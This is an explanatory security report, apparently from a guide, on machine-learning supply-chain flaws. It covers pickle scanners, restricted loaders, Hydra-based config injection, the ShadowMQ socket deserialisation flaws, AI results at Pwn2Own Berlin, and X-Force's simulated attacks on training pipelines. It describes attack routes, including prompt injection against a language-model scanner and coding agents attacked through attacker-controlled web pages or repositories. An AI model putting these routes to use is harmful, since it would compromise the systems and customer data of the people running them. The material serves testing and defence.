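A scanner inspects a pickle file without loading it. It first locates the pickle data, which may be inside a zip archive with other files. It then reads the steps for rebuilding the model, without running them, and records the name of every Python function or class that a step would import. It compares those names with a list. Most steps in a harmless file rebuild tables of numbers, so one that imports Python's function for running system commands stands out.

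The list can be a blocklist, which names forbidden functions, or an allowlist, which names permitted ones. A blocklist raises few false alarms but misses any dangerous function that its author didn't think of, and Python's add-on packages contain many functions that can run code. An allowlist catches those, but it also flags every harmless function that nobody has added yet. Machine-learning libraries define hundreds of classes and add more with each release, so someone has to keep updating the allowlist.

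Some functions belong on neither list. Python's `getattr` fetches a named part of an object. The popular YOLO image-recognition models use it to rebuild one of their layers, and an attacker can use it to reach something dangerous. To tell these uses apart, a scanner has to look at what the function fetches and what the file does with the result.

### How often scanners are wrong

Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own, DITTO, on 92 malicious and 959 harmless files. The error rates below count only the files that each scanner could read.

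| Scanner | Method | Files read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | Allowlist | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | Allowlist, then a language model | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

ModelScan's 8.4% represents seven malicious files that it missed. It also failed to read about nine others, so a team that treated a failed scan as a clean one would have let through about 16 of the 92 malicious files. Fickling's 99.5% comes mostly from its default allowlist, which permits only a few of Python's built-in functions but can be extended.

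False alarms matter more in practice than the table suggests, because malicious files are much rarer on a real site than in a test set. If ten files in every 10,000 were malicious, PickleScan's error rate would produce about 2,870 false alarms, and DITTO's about 70. The true rate for ordinary files may be lower, since Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of the 959 harmless files. But Qin and colleagues also checked by hand the 21 files in their sample of popular repositories that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and all 21 were harmless.

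DITTO gets its low error rate by using context. It finds the pickle data with the machine-learning library's own code, then simulates the steps and records the risky ones instead of running them. A language model then checks the relevant part of the record to determine whether the file is only rebuilding a model. DITTO takes about four seconds per file, compared with a fraction of a second for the other scanners.

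The result depends heavily on which language model reads the record. DITTO made no errors with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, but with GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that ran a harmless command. The record also contains text that the attacker wrote, which could include a prompt injection. DITTO resisted the one attempt its developers describe, but they concede that a more sophisticated one might succeed. The developers also built the test set, so an independent test could well give a worse result.

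A year earlier, Kellas and colleagues had reported similar figures for ModelScan, which missed 9 of their 84 malicious files and flagged 16 of 252 harmless ones. Qin and colleagues reused most of those files, so the two results are not independent. They dropped one file from the malicious set after finding that it was harmless, which shows that the labels in such tests can be wrong. Kellas and colleagues also tested ModelTracer, which loads each file and monitors what it does. It raised no false alarms but missed 40 of the 84 malicious files, because it checks for only a few kinds of system activity and ignores files being read or written.

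Hugging Face combines several scanners and shows the most severe result. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tested this system with the site's permission. Two of their malicious files were labelled "Safe". Both were in Skops, a format that Hugging Face introduced but none of the scanners supported. Two harmless models were labelled "Unsafe" because they contained a type of layer that can hold Python code, although the code in them did nothing. For the Skops files, "Safe" meant only that no scanner had found anything, and a label such as "not checked" would have been accurate.

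Attackers can also design files to get past scanners. Some files exploit differences between where a scanner and the loading program look for pickle data. Others combine steps to produce a harmful effect that checking names one at a time doesn't catch.

### Loaders that refuse

A restricted loader applies an allowlist while it loads a file and stops if the file requires anything not on the list. Users don't have to interpret warnings, but a harmless model that needs an unlisted function won't load. PyTorch, the most widely used framework for building such models, has had a restricted loader since 2022 and has used it by default since version 2.6, released in January 2025.

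In tests by Kellas and colleagues, PyTorch's loader blocked all 84 malicious files but also refused 95 of the 252 harmless ones. Developers tend to respond to such refusals by switching the protection off. The maintainers of flair, a text-processing library, did this in the library's loading code, so its users lose the protection without choosing to.

PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, writes a separate allowlist for each library. It analyses the library's source code to work out which classes and functions a genuine model of that library would need. This takes about 14 seconds and has to be repeated only when the library changes. If a file refers to anything else, PickleBall puts in an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program tries to use it. As a result, the unused training records left in many models no longer prevent loading.

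PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious files but also refused 51 harmless ones. Most of the refused files were YOLO models, in which the same class can appear under two names. PickleBall recognised only one of the names, so it loaded just 15 of the 51 models from the newer YOLO library. For five of the 16 libraries, the researchers had to edit the source code by hand before the analysis would work.

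Neither loader stops every attack. An attacker may still find a harmful way to use permitted functions. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) built files that got past many scanners and PyTorch's default loader. Three months later, Qin and colleagues still stated that nobody had found such an exploit against PyTorch's allowlist.

### The Merlin checkpoint flaw

A restricted loader protects only programs that use it. Transformers4Rec, the library in NVIDIA's Merlin for building recommendation systems, saves checkpoints of the model and its training state during training, so that training can resume after an interruption.

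Girnus (2025), in *CVE-2025-23298*, describes how Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative found a flaw in a machine-learning library by reading the code that such frameworks use to save and load models. The library's function for restoring checkpoints called PyTorch's loader without setting any restrictions. The researchers built a checkpoint containing a system command, which ran before the library had loaded any of the model's weights. In production, such programs often run with administrator rights, which the attacker would then gain.

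The researchers reported the flaw on 22 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its advisory on 13 August. The repaired function accepts only approved classes. Girnus calls the flaw critical, while Tenable's *CVE-2025-23298* (2025) gives it a severity score of 7.8 out of 10, which counts as high. Because the old call set no restriction of its own, the risk probably also depended on the user's version of PyTorch.

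In December 2025, after the repair, stack.watch's *Deserialization Flaw in NVIDIA Merlin4Rec Trainer (CVE-2025-33213)* (2025) listed another unsafe loading flaw in the library's training component. Testers who find one unsafe call should search the rest of the code for others like it.

A model scanner would probably flag the researchers' checkpoint because it contained an ordinary system command. But teams usually scan what they download, and a checkpoint may come from a colleague or a shared folder instead. Girnus notes that developers often assume these files are safe.

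### Safer formats and the three flaws that Unit 42 found

Safetensors, a format from Hugging Face, avoids the problem by storing only numbers and some descriptive text. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes the layout as a short header listing the file's contents, followed by the raw numbers. The file contains no instructions to run, so loading it means copying numbers into memory. Kellas and colleagues report that independent security audits support the format's reputation for safety.

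Besides these numbers, a program needs the model's structure, such as how many layers there are and of what kind, which comes from separate code or a settings file. Some formats put everything in one file and describe the structure as text in JSON, a common data format. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in two systems that promise safe loading this way, Skops and the `safe_mode` setting of the Keras framework. All six let a model run an attacker's code, in some cases because the software fell back on an older, unsafe format without warning. Google's security team told them that it no longer treats `safe_mode` as a security boundary. But the name reassures users, and in a survey of 53 practitioners, average comfort with loading a shared Keras model rose from 4.5 to 7.8 out of 10 when the setting was on.

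In January 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, reported a similar problem in three libraries. NVIDIA's NeMo is a framework for building AI models, Salesforce's Uni2TS forecasts trends in data, and FlexTok, by researchers at Apple and the Swiss university EPFL, processes images. All three read a model's settings and passed them to Hydra, a configuration library maintained by Meta.

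Hydra's `instantiate` function creates an object from a class name and arguments. The three libraries used it to build their own components, such as layers of a certain size, but it also accepts the name of any Python function, including one that runs text as code. An attacker could replace the class name in a popular model's settings with the name of such a function, without changing the model's weights. Unit 42's harmless demonstration file printed "Hello world" when a library loaded it.

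| Library | Where the altered text goes | Repair | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | A settings file packed together with the weights | Version 2.3.2, with an allowlist and a check of what each name refers to | CVE-2025-23304 |
| Uni2TS | A settings file next to the safetensors file | Allowlist, 31 July 2025 | CVE-2026-22584 |
| FlexTok | The settings file, or the header of the safetensors file itself | Allowlist, June 2025 | None listed |

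Unit 42 credits the discovery to Prisma AIRS, a Palo Alto Networks product, but doesn't explain how it found the flaws. Palo Alto Networks notified the developers in April 2025. By December it had found no attacks using the flaws, although the NeMo flaw had probably existed since 2020 and more than 700 models on Hugging Face used NeMo's format.

The public records were late and inconsistent. The Uni2TS flaw received its CVE only in January 2026, more than five months after the fix, so CVE checks would have missed it until then. Unit 42 rates the flaw's severity as high, while *CVE-2026-22584* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, lists it as critical, at 9.8 out of 10. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025) describes the NeMo flaw as code injection but files it under path traversal, a category for flaws that let an attacker reach files outside a permitted folder, so a search by category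 could easily miss it.

A scanner that looks only for pickle would miss all three. Uni2TS and FlexTok work exclusively with safetensors files, which contain no pickle data. A NeMo file may contain pickle data, but that data can be clean. The harmful part is a line of text in valid settings, and it is dangerous only because the library calls whatever the line names. To recognise it, a scanner needs a rule for how each library uses its settings. Unit 42 counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, almost 50 of which use Hydra in some way.

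Testers therefore have to examine the library as well as the file. They can trace in the source code where a model file's contents go after loading. A static rule that reports every use of `instantiate` on those contents would have pointed to all three flaws. Testers can also load a test model whose settings name a harmless function and check whether the function runs.

### Hydra's own repair

Hydra's developers first repaired it with a blocklist of dangerous functions. Unit 42 found the list trivial to evade, because Python often makes the same function available under several names. A simple allowlist of trusted packages has a similar weakness, since a trusted package may itself import something dangerous. NeMo's repair deals with this by importing the object a name refers to and checking what it is before calling it.

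Hydra received its own CVE in August 2026. The US vulnerability database entry, NVD's *CVE-2026-68508 Detail* (2026), records the flaw as fixed in version 1.3.4, which blocks certain targets. But Hydra's documentation page *Execution whitelist* warns users of 1.3 not to rely on the blocklist as a security boundary. A company that updated to 1.3.4 would pass a CVE check but could still be at risk if it loaded settings from untrusted sources.

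Version 1.4, which the documentation lists as a release candidate, introduces an allowlist, and version 1.5 will remove the blocklist. The allowlist has to come from the application's own code, because if the settings could supply it, an attacker could use them to get a malicious file approved.

### What a signature proves

A publisher can also sign a model, so anyone who downloads it can check who published it and whether the files have changed since. The OpenSSF Model Signing format does this with a signed list of hashes, short fingerprints computed from each file. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but companies must still set up the check by hand on the servers that download them.

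*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) notes that publishers often sign a model's weights but not its templates and descriptive files, because people expect to edit those files. An attacker could then alter a Uni2TS settings file without invalidating the signature on the weights.

Many people also run a quantised copy of a model, which stores the numbers less precisely so that it fits on a smaller machine. Usually someone other than the original developer makes the copy, so the developer's signature doesn't apply to it. The maker can sign it, but that doesn't prove the copy is faithful. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, checked whether outsiders could repeat the conversion and compare the results. None of the 198 popular repositories they examined recorded enough information to do so. When they supplied two missing details for four of the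 repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly, so better records would solve much of the problem.

The Merlin and NeMo cases call for different defences.

| Defence | Checkpoint with code in its pickle data (Merlin) | Settings that name a harmful function (NeMo) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle scanner | Usually flags it | Misses it | False alarms that someone has to check |
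| Safetensors | Leaves no place for the code | No protection, because the settings are separate from the weights | Structure must come from elsewhere |
| Restricted loader | Blocks it, except for some specially built files | No protection, because the library makes the call itself | Refuses some harmless models |
| Signature | Reveals tampering after signing | Reveals tampering if it covers the settings | Every server must check it |

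Of the four, only a signature can help in both cases, but it doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker. Unit 42 expects an attacker to publish an "improved" version of a popular model, and the attacker could give that version a valid signature. The shop's developer could follow Girnus's advice and load models from unfamiliar publishers in an isolated environment. That environment should contain no passwords and have no access to the ticket database, so that any malicious code that runs there has little to steal.

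## Inference servers: the ShadowMQ flaws and the Pwn2Own contest

An isolated environment protects the shop's developer while they try out a model, but the finished assistant has to answer customers, so its inference server must accept requests from outside. For a small model, the server can be a single program on one machine. A large model may not fit in the memory of one GPU, the type of processor that does most of the calculation, in which case the server splits it across several GPUs and sometimes several machines.

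A customer's question then passes through several programs. A web server checks the login and converts the text into tokens. A scheduler groups the question with others that have just arrived and sends the group to worker processes, usually one per GPU. The workers calculate the next token together, repeating this until the answer is complete. These programs constantly exchange messages, which many developers send with ZeroMQ, an open-source library that moves data quickly between programs through network connections called sockets.

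Only the web server checks the login. Developers often leave the sockets behind it unprotected because they expect only the server's own programs to connect. But if the code opens a socket on all of the machine's network addresses, anyone who can reach the machine can write to the scheduler directly without logging in. The programs that read from these sockets hold the model and customers' questions.

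### The flaw in Llama Stack

In September 2024, the security company Oligo Security reported such a socket in Llama Stack, Meta's framework for building applications on its Llama models. According to Oligo Security's *CVE-2024-50050*, the framework's default inference code read messages with `recv_pyobj`, a convenience function in the Python version of ZeroMQ that passes the bytes it receives straight to pickle. An attacker could send the same kind of data that a malicious model file contains over the network, and the server would load it on arrival, so the attacker didn't have to wait for someone to load a file.

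Meta released a fixed version on 10 October, 11 days after the report. The new version uses JSON messages instead of pickle and checks that their contents have the expected types. Meta gave the flaw a severity score of 6.3 out of 10, while the security company Snyk gave it 9.3 or 9.8, depending on the version of the scoring system. The gap probably comes from different assumptions about who can reach the socket.

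The maintainer of the Python library agreed that `recv_pyobj` is unsafe with untrusted data, but said that Llama Stack had chosen to use it on an open socket. The library's documentation now warns about the risk, and its examples show programs signing their messages. The function still exists, so any developer who skips the warning can make the same mistake.

### The same flaw in five more projects

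Oligo's researchers then found nearly identical code in five other inference frameworks. They published the series in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ. The dates below come from Oligo's timeline.

| Project | Date | CVE | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | October 2024 | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| vLLM | May 2025 | CVE-2025-30165 | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
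| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | May 2025 | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check on who sent each message |
| Max Server (Modular) | June 2025 | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a format for plain data |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None | None | No fix by November 2025 |
| SGLang | None | None by November 2025 | Incomplete fixes |

Oligo lists the vLLM flaw as fixed, but vLLM's maintainers decided not to fix it. According to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*, they considered the fix too invasive for an old engine that had been off by default since version 0.8.0. Anyone who still runs that engine across several machines remains exposed and has to rely on a secure network.

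The attack on vLLM is also harder than Oligo's summary suggests. The vulnerable program runs on the secondary machines and connects out to the primary one, so an attacker has to take over the primary machine or redirect the traffic between them. A port scan would not reveal the flaw because it looks for programs that accept connections.

NVIDIA protected TensorRT-LLM with an HMAC, a short code that the sender calculates from the message and a secret key. The receiver recalculates the code to check the message before loading it. This stops an attacker without the key, but presumably not one who has taken over a program that holds it. Sources again disagree on the severity. The Hacker News gives 8.8 and Oligo 9.3, although the official record at GCVE (2025) describes an attacker who already has local access to the server. A year later, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) listed another unsafe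 deserialisation flaw in a different server component of TensorRT-LLM, affecting versions before 1.2.

Oligo has direct evidence of copying for two of the six projects that share the flaw. SGLang's vulnerable file begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The Llama Stack flaw was the first that Oligo found. The Hacker News calls it the root cause, but Oligo gives no evidence that vLLM's or NVIDIA's developers copied from Meta. Those developers may have picked the same convenient function independently. A search for the flaw therefore has to find independent uses of the function as well as copies.

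Oligo also searched the internet for the bytes that open every ZeroMQ connection and found thousands of reachable sockets, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. The number of vulnerable servers can't be inferred from this total, because all kinds of programs use ZeroMQ and most of them may never load pickle data.

Attackers have exploited open AI services before, including Langflow's workflow endpoint. In the ShadowRay campaign, they installed cryptocurrency miners on servers running Ray, a framework that spreads AI work over many machines. Ray accepted jobs without a login, which its developers considered acceptable on the trusted networks they designed it for.

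### Turning one finding into a rule

Once a team understands a flaw, it can write a static analysis rule that describes the dangerous code and run it over hundreds of projects. The invented Python functions below all do the same thing and are equally dangerous if a stranger can reach the socket.

```python
def read_direct(sock):
    return sock.recv_pyobj()

def read_split(sock):
    message = sock.recv()
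    return pickle.loads(message)

def read_helper(sock):
    message = sock.recv()
    return unpack(message)  # in another file; calls pickle.loads
```

The obvious rule reports every call to `recv_pyobj`. It finds `read_direct` and would have found the flaw in Llama Stack, but it misses `read_split`, where a developer has written out the two steps of `recv_pyobj`. To catch `read_split`, the rule has to treat all data from a socket as untrusted and report any that reaches `pickle.loads`. A scanner that follows data only within a single function will still miss `read_helper`, as will a rule that doesn't cover `dill`, an add-on package that works like pickle and can run code in the same way.

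The team should confirm that the rule raises a warning on the vulnerable version of the original project but not on the repaired version. After the wider search, the team has to check whether an outsider can reach the socket in each match. Sockets that accept connections only from their own machine are much less urgent. The remaining matches need a dynamic test, in which the tester sends an isolated copy of the server a message that does something harmless, such as creating an empty file.

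A broader rule can report every use of pickle. This produces too many warnings across hundreds of projects, but it's practical for a single one. Orca Security, a cloud security company, counted more than 20 uses of `pickle.loads` in SGLang, which an engineer could read through in about a day.

Checking installed packages against a list of CVEs would not have found the flaw in SGLang. SGLang's developers had copied the vulnerable code from vLLM, so vLLM was not among SGLang's installed packages, and SGLang had no CVE of its own for the flaw. Oligo calls such known but unlisted flaws "shadow vulnerabilities".

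### SGLang in 2026

SGLang's developers did not remove the remaining uses of pickle, and researchers kept finding more. The table lists the cases published between March and July 2026 by CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

| Published | CVE | Part of SGLang | How the data is loaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March | CVE-2026-3059 and CVE-2026-3060 | Message broker for image generation; receiver for encoded data | Raw message passed to `pickle.loads` |
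| 18 May | CVE-2026-7301 | Scheduler for image generation | Raw message passed to `pickle.loads` |
| 18 May | CVE-2026-7304 | Optional functions that adjust the model's output | `dill.loads` |
| 16 July | CVE-2026-14890 | Backup system for models split into "experts" | Raw message passed to `pickle.loads` |
| 30 July | CVE-2026-15969 | Loading of small add-on weights | Restricted loader with an incomplete blocklist |

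A rule that matched only `recv_pyobj` would have missed all of these. The add-on loader's blocklist failed in the same way as Hydra's first fix.

Orca reported the March flaws on 4 February. The maintainers did not answer Orca or CERT/CC, so a CERT/CC researcher wrote a patch. The patch made the broker accept connections only from its own machine and switched its messages to msgpack, but the broker still used pickle for any message that msgpack couldn't read. Orca points out that an attacker's pickle data would fail the msgpack step and then be loaded with pickle. Orca considered the fallback acceptable for a short transition because outsiders could no longer reach the socket. A tester who checked only that the new messages worked would have missed the fallback.

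SGLang 0.5.10 eventually addressed the March flaws, according to CERT/CC. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) and the notes that followed listed no patch for the later flaws at publication. By July the maintainers had started moving to msgpack, but a setting that kept pickle on was still enabled by default, according to CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). CERT/CC advises users to turn that setting off.

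A settings audit could have missed the March broker flaw, as it would have missed marimo's. SGLang's code ignored the setting for the broker's network address and opened the socket on every address. A port scan from another machine would have found the open socket if the tester had switched on image generation, because SGLang's standard text-only set-up doesn't start the broker.

Antiproof, a security research group, independently found that flaw and reported it to SGLang's maintainers on 10 March, a day before Orca published its own account. Orca knew of no attacks using the flaw at that point, but the two teams found it within five weeks of each other, so it is not hard to find.

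### How Pwn2Own works

A rule finds only variants of a flaw that someone already understands. Vendors can look for unfamiliar flaws by letting outsiders attack their products. Pwn2Own is the best-known contest for this. Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, the group that found the Merlin checkpoint flaw, has run it for 19 years and held the 2025 and 2026 spring contests in Berlin.

Contestants prepare attacks on current, fully patched products and demonstrate them live. According to Trend Micro's account of the 2025 contest, they have 30 minutes to make an attack work. Vendors know in advance which products are on the list but not which flaws contestants will use. A winning attack must use zero-days, which are flaws the vendor doesn't know about. If the vendor already knows the flaw, or an earlier contestant has used it, the organisers call the result a collision and usually pay less. A random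 draw decides the order of the attempts, and prizes fall after the first success on a product. Vendors receive the details afterwards and have 90 days to publish a fix.

The rules also define what counts as breaking an AI product. Under the rules in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026* (Childs, 2026), an attack on a coding agent had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or a code repository, and go through an ordinary use of the agent. Persuading the model to produce forbidden text counted only if the attack crossed a security boundary, and attacks that needed the user to switch off permission checks did not count. Prompt-injection contests, by contrast, pay people for steering the model.

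### The AI results of 2026

The 2026 contest ran from 14 to 16 May. Researchers demonstrated 47 unique zero-days and won $1,298,250, according to the last day's report, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026). Much of this was for non-AI products, including Windows and web browsers. The daily results for AI products add up to 26 attempts and $496,250, about 38% of the money.

| Product | Purpose | Attempts | Full wins | Collisions | Failures | Paid |
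|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | Coding agent | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | $90,000 |
| Claude Code | Coding agent | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | $70,000 |
| Cursor | Coding agent | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $45,000 |
| LiteLLM | Passes requests to different models | 3 | 1 | 1, plus 1 partial | 0 | $65,750 |
| LM Studio | Runs models on a desktop computer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | $60,000 |
| Ollama | Runs models on one's own machine | 1 | 0 | 1 partial | 0 | $28,000 |
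| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Gives containers access to GPUs | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | $75,000 |
| NVIDIA Megatron Bridge | Converts models between formats | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | $42,500 |
| Chroma | Database for AI search | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | $20,000 |
| Oracle Autonomous AI Database | Database | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | $0 |

In a partial collision, the contestant combined new flaws with a known one. The Claude Code row includes an attack that the Childs schedule listed under Claude Code but the results list under Claude Desktop.

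Until vendors could fix the flaws, the organisers published only short labels for them, and for some products no labels at all. The winning attack on LiteLLM combined three flaws, including code injection and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Childs reported on the first day that one team had used five flaws to break LM Studio. On the second day, another team broke it with a single code injection flaw.

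The successful attack on Chroma used an integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the memory reserved for it, and a race condition, where the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. One of the attacks on the Container Toolkit used memory that the program had already released, according to Childs. These types of flaws are decades old and unrelated to language models.

Two of the three winning flaws in Megatron Bridge resemble those in the model libraries that Unit 42 examined. One was an allowlist that permitted too much. The other let outside input choose which class or code the program used, as Hydra's `instantiate` function did. The third was a path traversal flaw that gave access to files outside the permitted folder.

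The label for one attack on Codex referred to the mishandling of special control characters in text, and another attacker "abused an external control". Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces the weaknesses of the three coding agents to similar sources. The agents rely on common developer tools, which have built up powerful features over the years, and they ask users to approve risks the users may be unable to judge.

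Trend Micro's wider report attributes the AI results to a "trust boundary problem". It argues that each successful attack on an AI product worked because the product accepted input from an outside tool or protocol without checking it. This explanation fits LiteLLM and the coding agents fairly well, but it's less convincing for the overflow in Chroma or the memory error in the Container Toolkit, unless "trusting input" covers almost any software flaw. The report says its writers missed some disclosure sessions because several ran at once. Trend Micro sells the monitoring products that the report recommends as a remedy.

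Most contestants used language models. In the disclosure sessions that Trend Micro describes, every contestant had used one, nearly always for the required written report and often to search for flaws. Everyone who used one to search for flaws reported many false alarms.

### Compared with 2025

Pwn2Own first included AI products in May 2025, with six targets in a single category.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
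|---|---|---|
| AI products on the list | 6 | 13 |
| AI products attacked | 4 | 10 |
| Attempts | 10 | 26 |
| Full wins | 4 | 14 |
| Collisions, including partial ones | 4 | 9 |
| Failures | 2 | 3 |
| Paid for attacks on AI products | $180,000 | $496,250 |

Other published totals for 2025 differ. Trend Micro counted twelve AI attempts, and SecurityWeek's *Hackers Earn Over $1 Million at Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) put the winnings at $140,000. The figures in the table are sums of the daily results in Childs's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) and match one contestant's published list.

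That contestant was the French security company FuzzingLabs, whose leaders, Ventuzelo and Benazzouz, explain the 2025 collisions in the conference talk *Breaking AI Inference Systems*. All four collisions involved NVIDIA's Triton, an inference server targeted in seven of the ten attempts. They say NVIDIA saw its products on the contest's list and, before the contest, assigned four engineers to examine the code of Triton and the Container Toolkit, who found more than 20 flaws.

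FuzzingLabs' own attack on Triton counted as a collision because NVIDIA already knew about the flaw but had not yet fixed it. Triton put a model's name into a system command without checking it, so an attacker could add a command of their choice to the name. NVIDIA released the fix in September 2025, four months after the contest, under a CVE with a severity score of 9.8. Until then, the attack worked on every Triton server that outsiders could reach.

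Some flaws also remained after NVIDIA's internal audit. Childs reported that Qrious Secure broke Triton with a chain of four flaws and that Wiz researchers broke the Container Toolkit with one that was new to NVIDIA. A year later, two more contestants broke the Container Toolkit. This is the clearest evidence in the results that exploitable flaws remain after a vendor's own testing, because NVIDIA had specifically searched that code.

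Full wins rose from 40% of attempts in the first year to 54% in the second, but this doesn't establish whether AI products became less secure. Chroma and the Container Toolkit were the only products attacked in both years. The 2026 target list also included coding agents for the first time, and contestants had another year of practice.

### Why the results can't rank products

People enter Pwn2Own only when they think they have a working attack, so the success rate is weak evidence of how hard a product is to break. Researchers who tried a product and found nothing don't appear in the results. A ranking would also depend on whether it counted full wins or working attacks. All four attacks on Claude Code worked on stage, but none was a full win, so counting only full wins might make it look like the safest coding agent. Trend Micro notes that two of the four didn't count as new because they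 repeated flaws from earlier in the same contest, so a different draw for the order of attempts could have changed who won.

Ollama faced one attack at Pwn2Own in 2026 and none in 2025, although it runs on many exposed servers. Trend Micro attributes this to Ollama changing so often that weeks of work may fail on the latest version. Four weeks before the 2025 contest, for example, FuzzingLabs found a memory flaw that a malicious model file could trigger. Two weeks later, Ollama's developers removed the flaw in a large rewrite, apparently without announcing a security fix.

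The Oracle database seems the strongest in the table, with one failed attempt, but the 2026 contest ran out of places and FuzzingLabs was among those turned away with an attack on that database, according to Hackread's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Hits Capacity as Rejected Hackers Release 0-Days* (2026). The group xchglabs reportedly had 86 flaws ready in NVIDIA products, PyTorch and other software, and sent them to the companies instead of using them in the contest.

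The rules also exclude some flaws. For Megatron Bridge, the organisers ruled out anything based on pickle, so the results contain no pickle flaws in that product, however many exist. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (flex0geek, 2026) describes findings in NVIDIA's Dynamo, which spreads inference over many machines. All of them fell into an excluded class, and the researcher reported them to NVIDIA's bug bounty programme. The contest also had no attempts on vLLM or SGLang, and CERT/CC published the May flaws in SGLang two days after it ended.

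### Contests and bounties in a testing programme

A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for flaws they report at any time of year. It can accept findings that a contest excludes or has no room for, but the company needs staff to read the reports. FuzzingLabs found seven flaws in Ollama between October 2024 and February 2025 and reported them through Huntr, a bounty platform for AI software. Several reports waited for months. One, submitted in December 2024, described how an attacker could trick Ollama into sending a user's login token to another server, and it got no assessment. Ventuzelo and Benazzouz say that another company's AI scanner later reproduced their demonstration exactly, and that company's proposed fix received the CVE.

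Contests add a deadline, and NVIDIA's pre-contest audit suggests that the deadline may be as useful as the attacks. Such an audit can start as soon as a product appears on the contest's list. But a contest happens at most a few times a year, and its organisers choose the products and how they are set up. An attack on a correctly installed LiteLLM does not show whether the shop has left its own copy open to the internet.

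The shop is too small to be a Pwn2Own target, but it may use products on the contest's list. At the 2026 contest, contestants successfully exploited nine of the ten AI products they attacked, and vendors had until mid-August to publish fixes. In the meantime, the shop could restrict which machines can connect to its inference server. It could also follow Trend Micro's advice to watch for AI software unexpectedly opening a command line, which would reveal many of these attacks even if nobody knew the underlying flaw.

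## Pipelines: a simulated attack on training and the LiteLLM compromise

The shop can lock down its inference server and still install something harmful on it. Two automated pipelines supply that server. One trains and registers models, and the other builds and releases the code around them. Both run unattended, so they need stored credentials where a person would otherwise log in.

The training pipeline starts when the shop retrains its assistant on new tickets. A notebook or script rents a cloud machine, which fetches the training code and tickets and runs the job. The machine saves the finished model to storage, and the best version gets an entry in the model registry, the catalogue from which the shop deploys its models. The release pipeline is the CI/CD pipeline described earlier, which often runs tests and security scans before publishing a new version.

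| Pipeline | Credential | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Access to the training code | Run commands on the machines that train the model |
| Training | Keys to the ticket database and other data stores | Copy customers' data |
| Training | Login for the model registry | Find and copy the best models |
| Training | Write access to model storage | Replace a model |
| Release | Access to the product's code | Change the product |
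| Release | Keys to outside services that the tests call | Use those services at the shop's expense |
| Release | Publishing rights on package and container sites | Release software in the shop's name |

### X-Force's attacks on training systems

IBM's X-Force Red team simulates attacks on companies at their request. Hawkins's *Becoming the trainer* describes seven attack scenarios that the team has carried out. They involve MLflow, an open-source program that records training runs and stores models, and two cloud services for training and running models, Amazon SageMaker and Microsoft's Azure ML.

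Every scenario starts with a valid credential, so none of them tests whether these services block attackers who don't have one. The table combines the two MLflow scenarios because one continues the other.

| Starting access | Route | What the attacker reached |
|---|---|---|
| A data scientist's Azure ML login, taken from their computer after a phishing attack | An MLflow password in plain text in a notebook | The MLflow server and copies of its models |
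| A token for the company's code store, found on a file share after a phishing attack | An altered project file that the training system fetched and ran | A command line on a SageMaker machine |
| Amazon keys with full control of SageMaker, found in a public GitHub account | A start-up script attached to a notebook machine | A command line with administrator rights |
| Amazon keys with read-only access, found in a public GitLab account | Ordinary download functions | Copies of the registered models |
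| Amazon keys that can also write to storage | A pickle model file replaced with a harmful one | A command line on the server that runs the model |
| An Azure token from a phished data scientist | The same replacement in Azure ML | A command line on the server that runs the model |

In the scenario that begins on a file share, the attacker uses the token to get into Azure DevOps and never accesses SageMaker directly. In Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for storing code, the attacker looks for the files that tell MLflow how to run a training job and adds a command to one of them. The training system fetches and runs the new version, as it would after any colleague's change. The attacker often finds more credentials in the training machine's environment variables, including logins for MLflow and the company's main data stores.

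In the scenario with a replaced SageMaker model, the attacker's keys could only read SageMaker, but they could write to S3, Amazon's general storage service, which held the model files. The attacker could replace the model without changing its registry entry, so an auditor who checked only who could edit the registry would have found nothing wrong. As with the Merlin checkpoint, a team that scans only what it downloads would also miss the replacement file.

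Hawkins's demonstration replaces the whole model, so the assistant would stop working and someone would probably notice. An attacker could instead add the command to the existing file and leave the model's answers unchanged. Hawkins advises testers to run this attack outside production. Using safetensors would prevent an attacker from getting a command line this way, but it wouldn't stop them from copying the model or swapping in one that behaves badly.

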